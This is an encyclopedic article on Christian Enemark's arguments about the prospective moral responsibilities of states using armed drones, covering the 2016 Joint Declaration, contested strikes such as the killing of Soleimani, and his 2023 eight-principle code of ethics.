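# Christian Enemark on the prospective moral responsibilities of states using armed drones

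## Armed drones and the 2016 declaration on responsible use

Christian Enemark, Professor of International Relations at the University of Southampton, argues that a state which acquires and uses armed drones takes on moral duties about its future conduct, and that obeying international law is not enough to fulfil them. Such duties are called prospective responsibilities, to distinguish them from retrospective responsibility, which is being answerable for what one has already done. The background to his argument is an October 2016 declaration in which the United States and several dozen other governments endorsed the "responsible" use of armed drones without defining the term.

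### What counts as an armed drone

In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark (2023) defines an armed drone as a reusable aircraft that has no human operator aboard, carries at least one weapon, and has sensors and communication links for directing that weapon. The word "reusable" excludes missiles and one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their targets. The definition also excludes armed vehicles on land or at sea, and unarmed drones that find targets for other weapons. Enemark accepts that all of these deserve ethical attention but omits them to keep his inquiry focused.

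The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) made nearly the same distinction in *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017), because the two kinds of drone differed in endurance. One-way attack drones of the time could stay in the air for between half an hour and seven hours, whereas the largest armed drones could circle for up to 40 hours, which gave their crews far more freedom to choose when and where to strike. The two definitions differ on autonomy, since UNIDIR studied only remotely piloted aircraft, while Enemark's definition also covers drones in which software does some of the work.

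The best-known armed drone is the American MQ-9 Reaper, which is 36 feet long and can carry up to eight Hellfire missiles. Its crew may sit on another continent, watching live video and steering over a satellite link. Because the signals can take several seconds to arrive, a second team near the runway handles take-off and landing. There are also much smaller armed drones that one person flies at short range, some carrying a single grenade or a rifle.

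Enemark and UNIDIR are concerned about the uses that armed drones encourage, though neither regards the weapon as inherently evil. A government may resort to force more readily when it risks no pilot. Drones can also linger unseen over remote districts, which suits covert forces, whose operations outsiders can rarely investigate.

### From three users to many

Enemark divides the history of armed drones into two "drone ages". In the first, from late 2001, only Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States used them. Israel built its own and struck mainly in nearby territories. The United Kingdom flew American-made drones over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The United States struck in those three countries and also in Libya, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, and its campaign away from conventional battlefields attracted most of the controversy. In Pakistan alone, US drones reportedly killed at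 least 2,300 people between 2004 and 2014, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures cited in *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* (Heyns, Akande and colleagues, 2016). The Bureau identified 420 of the dead as civilians, about 150 of them children.

The second age began in 2015, as more states started making and buying armed drones. In September of that year the Pakistani army announced its first drone strike, using its own Burraq against three alleged terrorists in North Waziristan. Nigeria used a Chinese-made drone against the insurgent group Boko Haram, in early 2016 according to Enemark and in 2015 according to UNIDIR. Iran began drone strikes in Syria, and Turkey brought into service the Bayraktar TB2, which it later sold widely. By 2019 Turkish drones were supporting one side in Libya's civil war and Chinese-made drones the other. Azerbaijan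 used Bayraktars in the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine used them against the Russian invasion in 2022.

The 2016 declaration thus came early in the second age. UNIDIR's highest estimate for 2017 was that 28 governments had armed drones, and it listed nine states that had used them in combat.

### The law that applies to a strike

Three bodies of international law are relevant to drone strikes. One is the law on the resort to force (*jus ad bellum*), which governs whether a state may use force on another state's territory. The United Nations Charter generally prohibits the use of force, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council has authorised it. A state may also strike a target on another state's territory if the government there consents.

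International humanitarian law applies only where an armed conflict exists. In such a conflict, a state may kill enemy combatants and members of an opposing armed group because of their status, whatever they are doing at the time. It may target civilians only while they directly participate in the fighting. Those planning an attack must take all feasible precautions, and the risk to bystanders must not be out of proportion to the military advantage they expect.

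International human rights law applies at all times, and outside armed conflict it is the main law on killing. Its standard is much stricter than that of the law of armed conflict. Agents of a state may intentionally kill only a person who poses an imminent threat to someone else's life, and only where capture or lesser force would not work. Killing a man asleep in his house may therefore be lawful if there is an armed conflict and he belongs to a party to it, but unlawful if there is no armed conflict.

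Heyns and colleagues argue that a strike must satisfy all the law that applies to it. Their argument is especially relevant to covert campaigns. A government that consents to foreign strikes on its soil can no longer object that they violate its sovereignty, but it cannot waive the right to life of the people there, because the attacking state owes them a direct obligation to respect it. Similarly, a valid claim of self-defence may justify crossing the border, but it does not excuse a breach of humanitarian or human rights law.

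The American strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani near Baghdad's airport in January 2020 shows how hard it can be to classify a strike. Enemark recounts that US officials presented the killing both as defence against attacks he was planning and as justice for earlier ones, while Iraq's prime minister condemned it as an assassination. Agnès Callamard, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, noted that neither the United States nor Iran had seemed to consider itself at war with the other. She therefore judged the strike under human rights law and found it an arbitrary killing.

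Governments do not dispute that this law covers drones, but UNIDIR found that they disagree about how it applies. The disputes concern how intense violence must be before there is an armed conflict, how far from the fighting that conflict extends, and how close an attack must be before it counts as "imminent". Secrecy makes these disputes harder to settle because outsiders often cannot establish the relevant facts.

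### The text of the Joint Declaration

In February 2015 the Obama administration adopted a policy requiring foreign buyers of American military drones to agree to "principles of proper use". It then looked for an international counterpart. On 5 October 2016 the State Department announced the Joint Declaration, a one-page political statement on the export of armed drones and their "subsequent use" by the buyers.

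In the preamble, the endorsing states warn that misuse of armed drones could fuel conflict, terrorism and organised crime. Five principles follow. The first is that international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law, applies to armed drones as it does to other weapons. The second is that states should export them responsibly and in line with existing arms control norms. The third is that exporters should follow the principles of existing export control regimes and consider a buyer's record of keeping its international obligations. The fourth concerns "appropriate voluntary transparency measures" on exports, with due regard to national security. The fifth is a resolution to "continue discussions" on how all states can transfer and use these systems responsibly. A proviso protects every state's legitimate interest in making, exporting or acquiring armed drones.

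The 2016 declaration became the reference point for responsible use of armed drones, but it contains very little about use. Three of its five principles deal only with exports. On use, the endorsing governments affirmed that the law applies, which nobody had denied, and agreed to keep talking. The transparency principle covers sales and does not commit governments to disclose strikes, their legal basis, or the number of people killed.

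AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016) lists the 45 states, including the United States, that endorsed the declaration at the outset. Jensen's *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (2016) reported 48 by the end of the month, and the total had reached 53 by August 2017. The major producers Israel, China, Russia and India did not endorse it, and DW's *Germany agrees to military drone convention* (2016) lists France and Pakistan as absent too. Comparing UNIDIR's two lists shows that, of the nine states that had used armed drones in combat, only the United States, the United Kingdom, Nigeria and Iraq endorsed the declaration, while Azerbaijan, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey did not.

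### A first step or a blank check

The declaration's sponsors defended it as a beginning. Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, called it "an important first step" towards comprehensive international standards, and said that talks on the details would start the following spring. Brian Nilsson, the official responsible for defence trade controls, told Defense News, in *White House rolls out armed drone declaration*, that the process was modelled on the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles. A small group of countries had first agreed on that code's principles, then worked out the details over several meetings, and many more countries joined later. Nilsson conceded that the absence of big exporters was "a fair criticism", but he thought export control arrangements were worth having even with few members.

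Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, saw some merit in this. He told Defense News that a process intended to stop the spread of drones would probably fail, but that one intended to promote responsible export and use could succeed. Such a process might eventually need all the exporters to take part, but in the meantime the United States could use the declaration to influence states that wanted to buy American drones.

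The sharpest early critic was Rachel Stohl, who led work on drones at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, and who concluded that "sometimes doing nothing is better than doing something." She compared an August draft with a later one and set out the differences in Defense News' *New draft on drone export rules more problematic than original* (2016). Negotiators had made nine additions and four rewrites, including the words "relevant" and "voluntary" and the proviso about legitimate interests. She thought the result was weaker than the export policy the United States had already adopted for itself. She also reported a fear among governments that the word "responsible" would let a state cite its endorsement of the text as proof of good conduct while copying the American practice of secret strikes and the American justifications for it. Governments that had endorsed the text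 might also see little reason to negotiate anything stricter.

Nilsson replied that she had mistaken the start of a process for its end. Several allies had also complained of a lowering of standards, he said, and many of them had since joined. Nilsson and his critic both thought the text lacked substance, but they disagreed over whether anything more substantial would follow. The Hague Code is a fair precedent for growth, with 138 subscribing states by 2017. But its subscribers accept specific commitments, such as annual declarations and notice of missile launches, and the Joint Declaration contained nothing comparable. It gave no date or forum for the promised discussions and did not describe what they should produce, so its value depended almost entirely on the follow-up.

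Another objection came from Article 36 (2017), a British disarmament organisation, which pointed out that the declaration contained no commitments beyond further discussion and did not acknowledge the harm that current users had done. In September 2017 it joined 18 other groups, including Amnesty International, Drone Wars UK and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, in a statement on *The development of international standards on the export and subsequent use* of armed drones. By then a core group of states was drafting more detailed standards, and the signatories feared that these would be "too low". They asked for a process open to every country and to affected communities, and for clear commitments with a procedure for reviewing them. They also wanted governments to be open about strikes and to have casualties recorded independently. They added that if "responsible use" remained part of the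 framework, states would have to agree on an understanding of it that at least met existing law.

UNIDIR reported a similar view after discussing the declaration with officials and experts at four symposiums. Most participants saw the declaration as the start of a discussion and an insufficient response in itself. In its own study, UNIDIR also argued that the problems armed drones raise will remain unsolved if each government decides for itself what is responsible.

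### Enemark before 2020

Enemark had already called for openness about strikes five years before the declaration. In *Drones over Pakistan* (2011), he applied three traditional tests to the American campaign: whether the strikes served a legitimate military objective, whether they discriminated between combatants and noncombatants, and whether the harm was proportionate to the expected military benefit. The evidence was too unclear to show whether the strikes met these tests. Enemark argued that persistent doubt was itself damaging because it weakened the international norms that restrain force and reduced the United States' credibility as a defender of them. He concluded that the United States should either give up the strikes or show publicly how they met the three tests.

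His book *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* (2014) turned from secrecy to risk. War has traditionally involved some mutual danger, and the soldier's virtue has rested partly on the courage to face it. A drone operator far from the battlefield faces no such danger. Enemark asked whether killing without risk still counts as war in the moral sense, or has become another kind of violence that the permissions of war do not obviously cover. He allowed that drones were in some respects an ethically superior way to fight, but he expected their continued and growing use to create more challenges than solutions.

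Both works were mainly about how to judge the drone violence of the time. The declaration raised the more general question of what duties any state has once it possesses armed drones. If responsible use means only lawful use, the fifth principle adds nothing to the first, and states had no need to "continue discussions" about it except to settle their disputes over the law. If it means something more, someone has to say what the additional duties are and why a law-abiding state should accept them. Enemark took up that task in a 2020 article, and in 2023 he was still asking, at the start of *A Code of Ethics for Drone Users*, what exactly it means to use an armed drone "responsibly".

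## Why Enemark holds that obeying the law is not enough

In 2020 Enemark published *On the Responsible Use of Armed Drones: The Prospective Moral Responsibilities of States* in *The International Journal of Human Rights*. The University of Southampton lists the article under DRONETHICS, the research project he led until 2023. During the project he worked out why a state might obey the law, or at least claim to, and still use drones wrongly. He brought many of these arguments together in *Moralities of Drone Violence*.

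### Prospective and retrospective responsibility

Prospective and retrospective responsibility are connected, since an engineer who neglects the safety of a bridge is usually to blame if it collapses. But blaming a state for a strike requires establishing the facts of that strike, which secrecy often prevents, whereas identifying a state's future responsibilities requires only general knowledge of what armed drones can do and how earlier owners have used them.

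Prospective responsibility therefore suits a weapon that is still spreading. When Enemark was finishing his book, the organisation Drone Wars counted fourteen states that had carried out drone strikes and fifteen others that were "near" to operating armed drones. Nobody could yet blame those fifteen for a strike, but they still had to decide on their targeting rules, training and how much to disclose. Enemark expected new owners to look to the American example. He also argued that the amount of drone violence would not depend on technology and politics alone, and that commitments to restraint might still affect it.

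### Whether a state can have moral duties

All of this assumes that a state can have moral duties distinct from those of the ministers and officers who act in its name. Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, defends this assumption. She argues that an institution is a moral agent if it has an identity that is more than the sum of its members, a structure for making decisions, continuity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states meet these conditions. They can weigh reasons and act on a decision that no single official made, and a promise still binds them after everyone who made it has left office.

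The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that institutions are not moral agents because they have no minds. In his account of collective responsibility, restated in 2025, only individual people are morally responsible, though often jointly. When several people act together towards a shared end, each is responsible for the outcome along with the others. A drone strike would be such a joint action, involving the analysts, the crew, the commander and the politicians who approved the campaign. Saying that the state has a duty to protect bystanders is then shorthand for saying that these people hold that duty together.

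Erskine and Miller were addressing the general question, not replying to Enemark. His conclusions could hold on either view, but different agents would bear the duties. If Erskine is right, a new government inherits its predecessor's duty to investigate a strike. If Miller is right, a principle addressed to "states" is incomplete until it specifies which office-holders must carry it out. Enemark writes mostly of "drone-using states", which fits Erskine's view more easily, although he also treats individual drone operators as moral agents.

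### Classifying a strike before judging it

In the book, Enemark first decides what kind of violence a strike is, then judges it by the moral standards for that kind. He thinks people often do this the wrong way round. Those who want to condemn a killing call it an assassination, which ends the discussion because nobody accepts that an assassination can be good, while those who want to defend it call it war because wars can be just. When the historian Avi Shlaim described Israel's 2008 offensive in Gaza as a massacre and "not a war", Enemark would have preferred him to call it a war and argue that it was unjust.

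Two of the book's four concepts of drone violence, warfare and violent law enforcement, describe what the state is doing. Enemark divides violent law enforcement into policing and punishment. His third concept, "tele-intimate" violence, describes the same act from the position of the operator, who watches a person closely on camera before killing them and risks moral injury. In "devolved" violence, software takes over functions that people used to perform. A single strike can be more than one of these, such as both warfare and tele-intimate violence.

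This wider range is one reason why he does not stop at the law, since no legal rule covers some of the wrongs he wants to discuss. He also draws on the political theorist Valerie Morkevičius, for whom law works on people from outside, whereas morality affects how they see themselves and so guides them "even if no one is looking". Covert strikes often go unobserved. A sceptic might answer that this calls for inspecting governments more and relying less on their consciences. In his 2023 policy brief for DRONETHICS, Enemark treats compliance with the law as the minimum standard of responsible use.

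The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan would reject the method at its first step, because he thinks one morality covers all killing. For him, whether someone may use force depends on which individuals are in the right. A robber who attacks a pedestrian is not permitted to use force, but the pedestrian may fight back and a passing police officer may help. McMahan thinks that even in war, a soldier who fights for an unjust cause is in much the same position as the robber.

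Enemark replies that it is far harder to tell who is in the right in war, since each side insists that it alone is just. He cites the just war theorist Michael Walzer, who argues that war forces people into collectives and makes it impossible to consider each person's moral standing. Enemark concludes that it is more useful to treat war and peace separately and hold soldiers and police to different standards. This argument is about what is workable, so McMahan could accept that nobody can reliably apply his standard on a battlefield and still maintain that it is correct.

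### The killing of Soleimani

The American strike that killed Qasem Soleimani in January 2020 also killed four Iranian officers and five members of Iraq's Popular Mobilisation Forces. According to Enemark, no state had previously used an armed drone to kill a high-level official of another state on the territory of a third.

The strike is easiest to defend as an act of war, because an enemy general is a legitimate target whatever he is planning. But this defence requires a war, and the UN rapporteur Agnès Callamard noted that neither government seemed to think there was one.

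If the strike was a kind of policing, its justification depends on what Soleimani was about to do. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo insisted that the threat was imminent. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, acknowledged that he had seen no specific evidence that American embassies were in danger, and Attorney General William Barr called the concept of imminence "something of a red herring". A police force would also have had to account for the nine other deaths.

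Officials said much that supports the punitive reading. The Defense Department held Soleimani responsible for the deaths of hundreds of American and coalition troops, and President Trump tweeted that imminence did not really matter because of the general's "horrible past". A past crime can justify punishment, but only after a trial, and Soleimani had not had one.

On the public evidence, then, the killing would have been permissible only as an act of war, but much of the official explanation fit policing and punishment instead. Callamard found the killing arbitrary but accepted that some drone strikes raise "genuine uncertainty" about the basis for justifying them. Enemark opens his book with the case because of this uncertainty, and in his introduction he does not settle what kind of violence it was.

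### Administrative executions

Enemark had already discussed drone strikes as punishment in *Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a collection he edited in 2021. His own chapter called some American strikes "administrative executions", a charge he returned to in the 2023 book. The collection's nine chapters began as papers from a July 2019 workshop in Southampton, which had fourteen participants and is described in *Emergent Ethics of Drone Violence*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of his project.

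His main example there is Jamal al-Badawi, whom the United States accused of organising the October 2000 attack on the warship USS *Cole* in Yemen, which killed seventeen sailors. A federal grand jury indicted him in 2003 on fifty counts, and the State Department offered up to five million dollars for information leading to his arrest. In January 2019 an American drone strike killed him as he drove alone in Yemen's Ma'rib region. Trump announced that the military had "delivered justice".

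Enemark classes this as a probable "personality strike", one aimed at a named individual. He holds that the United States was not party to an armed conflict in Yemen. No court had approved the killing. If the purpose was punishment, the standards of criminal justice apply, including the presumption of innocence and a fair trial. These procedures exist because without them nobody can be confident that the person killed is guilty. An administrative execution imitates criminal justice, but officials in the executive branch make the decision.

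He connects the practice with an American tradition of "wild justice", from the lawmen of the western frontier to the films of Clint Eastwood, in which legal procedure gets in the way of deserved revenge. He qualifies the comparison by noting that after the Second World War the United States insisted on trials for Nazi leaders, when Stalin wanted to kill up to 100,000 Germans and the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, favoured summary executions.

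The charge depends on a government's purpose, so how widely it applies is uncertain. Enemark concedes that it is unclear whether officials saw al-Badawi as a criminal or a combatant, or whether they meant to punish an old attack or prevent a new one. The Obama administration had treated personality strikes as acts of war. A Justice Department memo that leaked in 2013 argued that killing an al-Qaeda leader who was an American citizen could be lawful if, among other conditions, the operation followed the law of war. The charge therefore fits best where officials spoke of delivering justice. Enemark also considers it morally risky to have judges approve the killings, and he does not see that reform as a simple answer.

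### Grey drone violence in Pakistan

Many American strikes in Pakistan targeted people whose names the CIA did not know. These "signature strikes" relied on patterns of behaviour that analysts associated with terrorism, such as transporting weapons, handling explosives or meeting known militants. The analysts used phone and computer metadata, aerial video and voice recordings. Most of the strikes took place in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a region on the Afghan border where Pakistan's government had limited control. The strikes were apparently meant to disrupt militants continuously, since people busy hiding have less time to recruit, train and plan.

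Enemark calls this "grey" drone violence because it is hard to classify as either warfare or law enforcement. He considers the greyness largely contrived. In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence reported 473 strikes outside "areas of active hostilities" over seven years, with between 2,372 and 2,581 "combatant" deaths and between 64 and 116 "non-combatant" deaths. Enemark notes doubts about the figures, but he is more interested in the categories, because combatants exist only in war and the government itself said there were no active hostilities in these places.

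The legal argument behind this came from Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser. In 2010 he said that a state could use force in self-defence without being in an armed conflict, and that if the self-defence was legitimate, the state did not have to give its targets legal process. That would create a third kind of lawful killing, free of the restrictions of peacetime. Two months later Philip Alston, then the UN rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that the boundaries between the different bodies of law were blurring.

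### The labels Enemark rejects

Some ethicists have proposed treating such strikes as *vim*, or force short of war, with its own moral rules meant to restrain governments. One version would forbid any incidental harm to civilians. Enemark objects that these ethicists have not defined *vim*. They distinguish it from war by its smaller scale, but wars can be small too, and a state using drones may see its violence as limited while the people underneath see full-scale war. He thinks the concept will not resolve the original uncertainty until someone can say where war stops and *vim* begins.

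Other scholars call the campaign terrorism because whole communities lived in fear while drones circled above them. Enemark accepts that the fear was real and sometimes caused psychological harm. But he defines terrorism as violence that deliberately targets civilians for a political purpose, and he finds little evidence that the United States did this as policy. He says reported "double-tap" strikes, in which a second missile kills people who have come to help the victims of the first, may be an exception.

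The comparison with empire has some historical basis, since Britain's Royal Air Force bombed Iraq and the North-West Frontier, later part of Pakistan, in the 1920s to keep order cheaply. But Enemark argues that imperial violence is used to take resources and to govern. British air power in Iraq supported a colonial administration with an interest in the country's oil. American drones did not help anyone rule or develop Pakistan's tribal areas, and the US government showed no wish to do either.

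Enemark uses the term "quasi-imperialistic" for a foreign power that dominates a population only thinly, through the constant threat of a strike, and is committed indefinitely to avoiding responsibility for that population's welfare. An occupying army must maintain order and basic services, but a state that only flies drones overhead can manage the risks to itself indefinitely and leave everything else to others.

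The label "quasi-imperialistic" is harder to reconcile with Enemark's method than he allows. He wants classification to come before moral judgement, and he faults the word "terrorism" for implying a verdict. Yet "quasi-imperialistic" hardly sounds neutral, and describing someone as avoiding responsibility is already a criticism. The concept does usefully identify the campaign's lack of a planned end, on which his moral case depends.

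### The right to life as the default

Enemark holds that morality still governs a strike that is neither war nor law enforcement. He starts from Walzer's remark that everyone is initially immune from attack, so the loss of that immunity needs explaining. War is one explanation. Outside war, the ordinary right to life still applies, and he finds that the American campaign violated that right in three respects.

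The first is necessity. Officials justified strikes by stretching the word "imminent". John Brennan, a White House adviser, called in 2011 for "a more flexible understanding" of it, and Attorney General Eric Holder later linked it to the "window of opportunity" for acting. Enemark objects that a state that strikes long before an attack gives up the chance to deal with the threat by other means, and has not shown that it needs to kill this person now.

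On proportionality, Enemark doubts that signature strikes brought much benefit. Most of the dead were reportedly low-ranking. Analysts could misread behaviour, and informants could invent accusations to settle private feuds. Even a correctly chosen target could no longer reveal other people's plans once dead. Meanwhile, the harm to bystanders grew for as long as the campaign lasted.

Enemark's most distinctive argument concerns discrimination between the dangerous and the innocent. A government may aim each strike only at suspects, but after years of experience it knows that its strikes will go on killing other people. Enemark calls such a campaign "eventually" indiscriminate. He borrows the philosopher David Rodin's idea of judging force by negligence as well as by intention, and argues that knowledge of deaths from past strikes creates a prospective responsibility to take greater and greater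 precautions in later ones. The United States made that duty harder to fulfil by striking where it considered careful investigation on the ground infeasible. In 2019 the Trump administration also stopped disclosing estimates of how many people such strikes had killed.

The argument depends on there having been no war, which is disputable for Pakistan. In August 2009, while Pakistan's army was fighting the Pakistani Taliban, a drone killed the group's leader, Baitullah Mehsud, and eleven other people. Someone could reasonably describe that strike as intervention in an existing armed conflict, in which case the more permissive rules would apply. Enemark's argument is stronger against strikes on unidentified people whose only link to any fighting was a pattern of behaviour.

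### Whether the law has a gap

The legal argument of Heyns and colleagues rules out the third kind of lawful killing that Koh's position would create. If a strike must satisfy every body of law that applies to it, self-defence alone cannot make it lawful, and people in Pakistan's tribal areas never lost their legal right to life.

Enemark largely agrees. Thompson Chengeta, one of Heyns's co-authors, later joined Enemark's project as a researcher, and Enemark treats the American doctrine as an unaccepted innovation. But this agreement weakens one argument for his conclusion that obeying the law is not enough. If human rights law already forbids the killings he condemns, grey drone violence shows that states evade the law or misclassify their strikes, and the remedy might be to enforce the existing rules. His partial reply is that international organisations have passed resolutions telling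 states to use drones in accordance with "international law" without resolving which law applies in the disputed cases, and a state left to decide for itself can give itself the benefit of the doubt.

His argument from accumulated deaths adds more, because Heyns and colleagues set out what makes a particular strike lawful, whereas Enemark asks what a government should have learned from all the strikes before it. A human rights lawyer might derive something similar from the existing duties to take precautions and to investigate deaths. Enemark makes it an explicit and continuing obligation to count the innocent dead, report the number, and keep trying to reduce it, even when each strike can be legally defended on its own.

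## The eight principles of the 2023 code of ethics

### How the code came about

The DRONETHICS project, funded by the European Research Council, ran from 2018 to 2023 and produced a model code for drone users. Two members of the team, Thompson Chengeta and Lindsay Clark, contributed ideas, and representatives of seven non-government organisations attended a workshop in London in March 2022. Enemark then published the text in a policy brief, *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics* (2023), for which he took full responsibility. By then Drone Wars counted 19 states that had carried out drone strikes, five more than when he was finishing his book.

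The code is voluntary, and Enemark addresses it to individuals as well as governments. He says states that have or want armed drones should write the code, or an amended version, into a national policy on responsible use. He wants military and police commanders to distribute it and promote discussion of it, and drone operators to talk with their colleagues about adhering to it. Several of the principles, however, concern decisions that no operator makes, such as whether to send ground troops.

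Five of the eight principles apply to any use of an armed drone, one applies only in armed conflict, and two apply only to law enforcement. In November 2023 Enemark restated five of the eight for armed forces only in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, an article for the website E-International Relations. He kept Combined Arms, Urgent Other-Defence, Operator Discretion, Human Agency and High Transparency, and called them "extra-legal". He left out the two policing principles and Binary Classification, whose main purpose is to keep drone strikes subject to existing law.

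### Binary Classification and the policing principles

Under Binary Classification, a state should use an armed drone only in armed conflict or for law enforcement. Enemark intends this principle to address grey drone violence, where doubt about which law applies can leave a wrong without a remedy. To comply, a state would use armed drones only in conflict zones or, for law enforcement, within its own territory. The United States could not then have defended the killing of Jamal al-Badawi in Yemen as law enforcement, though it could still have called the strike an act of war. In his book, Enemark insists on objective criteria for deciding whether a war exists, but the code does not specify who would apply them.

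Enemark expects that police forces may soon want small armed drones, and two principles would govern their use. Equal Assessor allows police to use one only if its operator can assess a threat to the public as well as an armed officer on the scene could. An operator with an aerial view may be unable to read a suspect's posture and demeanour, and so may respond violently to someone who is not dangerous. Graduated Response allows police to use a lethal weapon only against a serious threat, and only if non-violent and non-lethal measures have failed or would fail. A drone on its own cannot push or handcuff anyone, or persuade a suspect to surrender to immediate arrest, so police who rely on it may kill too readily.

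The two policing principles are hard to satisfy together. According to the commentary in *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics*, Equal Assessor restricts armed drones to situations where it is physically impossible to place an officer on the scene. Yet Graduated Response restricts them to operations where officers sent to the scene begin dealing with the threat. Perhaps both could be satisfied when officers have arrived but cannot get near the suspect. Otherwise, the two principles together nearly ban armed police drones. That may suit Enemark, who doubts that armed drones would often improve how police use violence.

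### Combined Arms and the temptation of easy war

The Combined Arms principle applies only in armed conflict. It requires a state to deploy armed drones together with ground troops, crewed ships or crewed aircraft, because a government that can fight without risking its own people may fight too often.

Enemark explains this temptation by going through the traditional conditions for a just resort to war. War should be a last resort, and leaders usually hesitate because soldiers may die and their families will grieve. Even in a bombing campaign, the enemy may capture a pilot. Drones remove these reasons to hesitate. They also make it easier to act without a just cause, since a government can strike people in case they are dangerous and then deny responsibility. And a war expected to bring few losses may prove unwinnable without heavier ones, for which the government never planned.

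His example is Libya in 2011, where the United States sent armed Predator drones to help protect civilians from their own government. The UN Security Council had authorised the intervention. President Obama decided that he did not also need the approval of Congress, because only drones were deployed at the time and the chance of escalation was low. Enemark objects that Congress lost the opportunity to consent, on behalf of the American people, to the risk that Obama was wrong.

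He accepts that making war easier is not always bad. Drones could quickly reach a place threatened with genocide, which might make a justified rescue more likely. They may also prevent escalation. In 2019 President Trump called off a strike on Iran that might have killed 150 people, and explained that nobody had been aboard the American drone that Iran had shot down. The political scientist Michael Boyle draws the opposite lesson, that a state with no pilot to lose may be more willing to provoke an attack. The temptation to go to war is therefore a plausible risk, but these cases do not show how often drones have led states into wars they would otherwise have avoided.

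The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that states have a duty to use drones to spare their soldiers unnecessary risk. Williams (2015), summarising Strawser in *Distant intimacy*, says the duty holds where the operation is justified and the drone does not make it harder to meet the tests of discrimination and proportionality. Williams also reports Asa Kasher's stronger view that a state must use technology to protect its soldiers even at greater risk to enemy civilians. Combined Arms works against the aim of protecting soldiers, since it keeps some people in danger whom drones might have replaced.

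Enemark replies that Strawser's argument works only if the state is determined to use force anyway. Otherwise, it can protect its soldiers by staying at peace. This is a good answer when a state is deciding whether to fight, but weaker once a just war has begun. Strawser could accept everything Enemark says about temptation and still ask why a particular soldier should face danger to make governments more cautious.

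The principle also has a loophole, because the other forces may belong to an ally. American drones in Libya were supporting allied forces, so the operation would seem to comply, even though the absence of American personnel was part of the reason for not consulting Congress. If restraint is to come from a government's fear of losing its own soldiers, putting an ally's soldiers at risk will restrain it much less.

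### Urgent Other-Defence

This principle permits the use of an armed drone only to protect someone who faces an immediate threat of death or serious injury. It would allow a crew to help troops or civilians under attack, but not to hunt individual enemies far from any fighting. A complying state would stop interpreting "imminence" broadly and would not strike people who might become dangerous at some unspecified time. In law enforcement, the principle rules out using a drone to execute a suspect or a convicted criminal.

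Enemark based the principle partly on what drone crews say about their work. Some British operators see themselves as guardians and put protecting allied troops above killing the enemy. Lewis Pine, a US Air Force officer, described success as being able to say that he had saved people on the ground. In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* (2019), Enemark had already suggested a narrower version, under which operators could kill only when friendly ground forces needed immediate defence. The 2023 principle extends this to anyone in danger.

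It also fits his answer to the question he raised in 2014, whether killing without risk still counts as war. In the 2023 book, Enemark argues that a distant operator's violence can count as warfare if it relieves an immediate danger to other people, whose risk the operator shares vicariously. If it protects nobody in this way, he thinks it must be judged by the stricter morality that applies outside war.

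Suppose a drone crew sees an enemy ammunition truck on an empty road, far behind the front, while nobody is under attack. International humanitarian law would normally allow the crew to destroy it, since the truck is a military target, its driver is a soldier and there are no bystanders. Urgent Other-Defence would forbid the strike because the ammunition is not yet an immediate threat to anyone. By the time it is, the enemy may have distributed it among many guns, some of them close to civilians.

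The principle restricts only drones, so the commander could still send a crewed jet to bomb the truck. That would put a pilot at risk and might leave less time to check the road for civilians. Enemark rightly points out that nobody can justify a drone strike by comparing it with a worse attack that would never have happened. In a war between two armies, however, the crewed attack may well happen if the drone strike does not.

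In his book, Enemark makes a much milder proposal than Urgent Other-Defence. He argues that drone users should meet a higher standard than other combatants because they can watch for longer, study recordings of their mistakes, and decide without fearing for their own lives. For example, they should not target people who only raise money for the enemy. When they can see that a target looks after a family, they should count the loss of a parent or spouse as harm to civilians. The crew could meet this standard and still destroy the truck. Urgent Other-Defence is easier to defend as a rule against long-planned killings of individuals than as a rule for attacking supply lines in a major war.

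### Operator Discretion and moral injury

The principle of Operator Discretion lets an operator refuse to take part in firing a weapon if he or she reasonably believes the killing would be wrong, even after commanders have authorised the strike. It is meant to prevent moral injury.

Moral injury comes from guilt or shame about what one has done to others, whereas post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) follows from fear for one's own life. A 2014 study led by Wayne Chappelle found PTSD symptoms in 4.3 per cent of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of military personnel returning from deployment. Enemark points out that a low rate of PTSD among people who were never in physical danger does not show that moral injury is rare.

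He gives three reasons to expect it. The most distinctive is that a drone's camera reveals the target's humanity. Distance usually makes killing easier because the killer sees less of the victim, as with the bomber crews of the Second World War. But a drone crew may watch a man for weeks as he drinks tea, shops for cigarettes and spends time with his family. After killing him, they may have to identify body parts on the screen. Operators also move daily between war and peace. Someone at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada can kill during a shift and then drive home to suburban Las Vegas, where killing is forbidden. Finally, remote operators lack the justification for killing that soldiers traditionally draw from risking their own lives.

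Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, recalled tracking five men as they carried explosives through Afghanistan. He and his colleagues waited until the men were asleep and then killed them. Bryant later called this "cowardly murder" and said he suffered from moral injury. Enemark acknowledges there is little evidence about how common such reactions are. Military secrecy keeps most researchers away, the few former operators who speak publicly may not be typical, and other operators are proud of their work. He therefore argues that the risk of moral injury exists but does not try to measure it.

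Some armed forces already allow drone operators some freedom to refuse. British Reaper crews have reportedly declined to fire when civilians might die, and an American Reaper pilot supporting ground troops must "consent to release" a weapon. Enemark recounts that members of a US military drone unit reportedly refused to kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and suspected terrorist in Yemen, because they thought it illegal without a trial. The refusal may have spared them a moral injury, but their commander was dismissed and the task went to the CIA, which killed al-Awlaki in September 2011.

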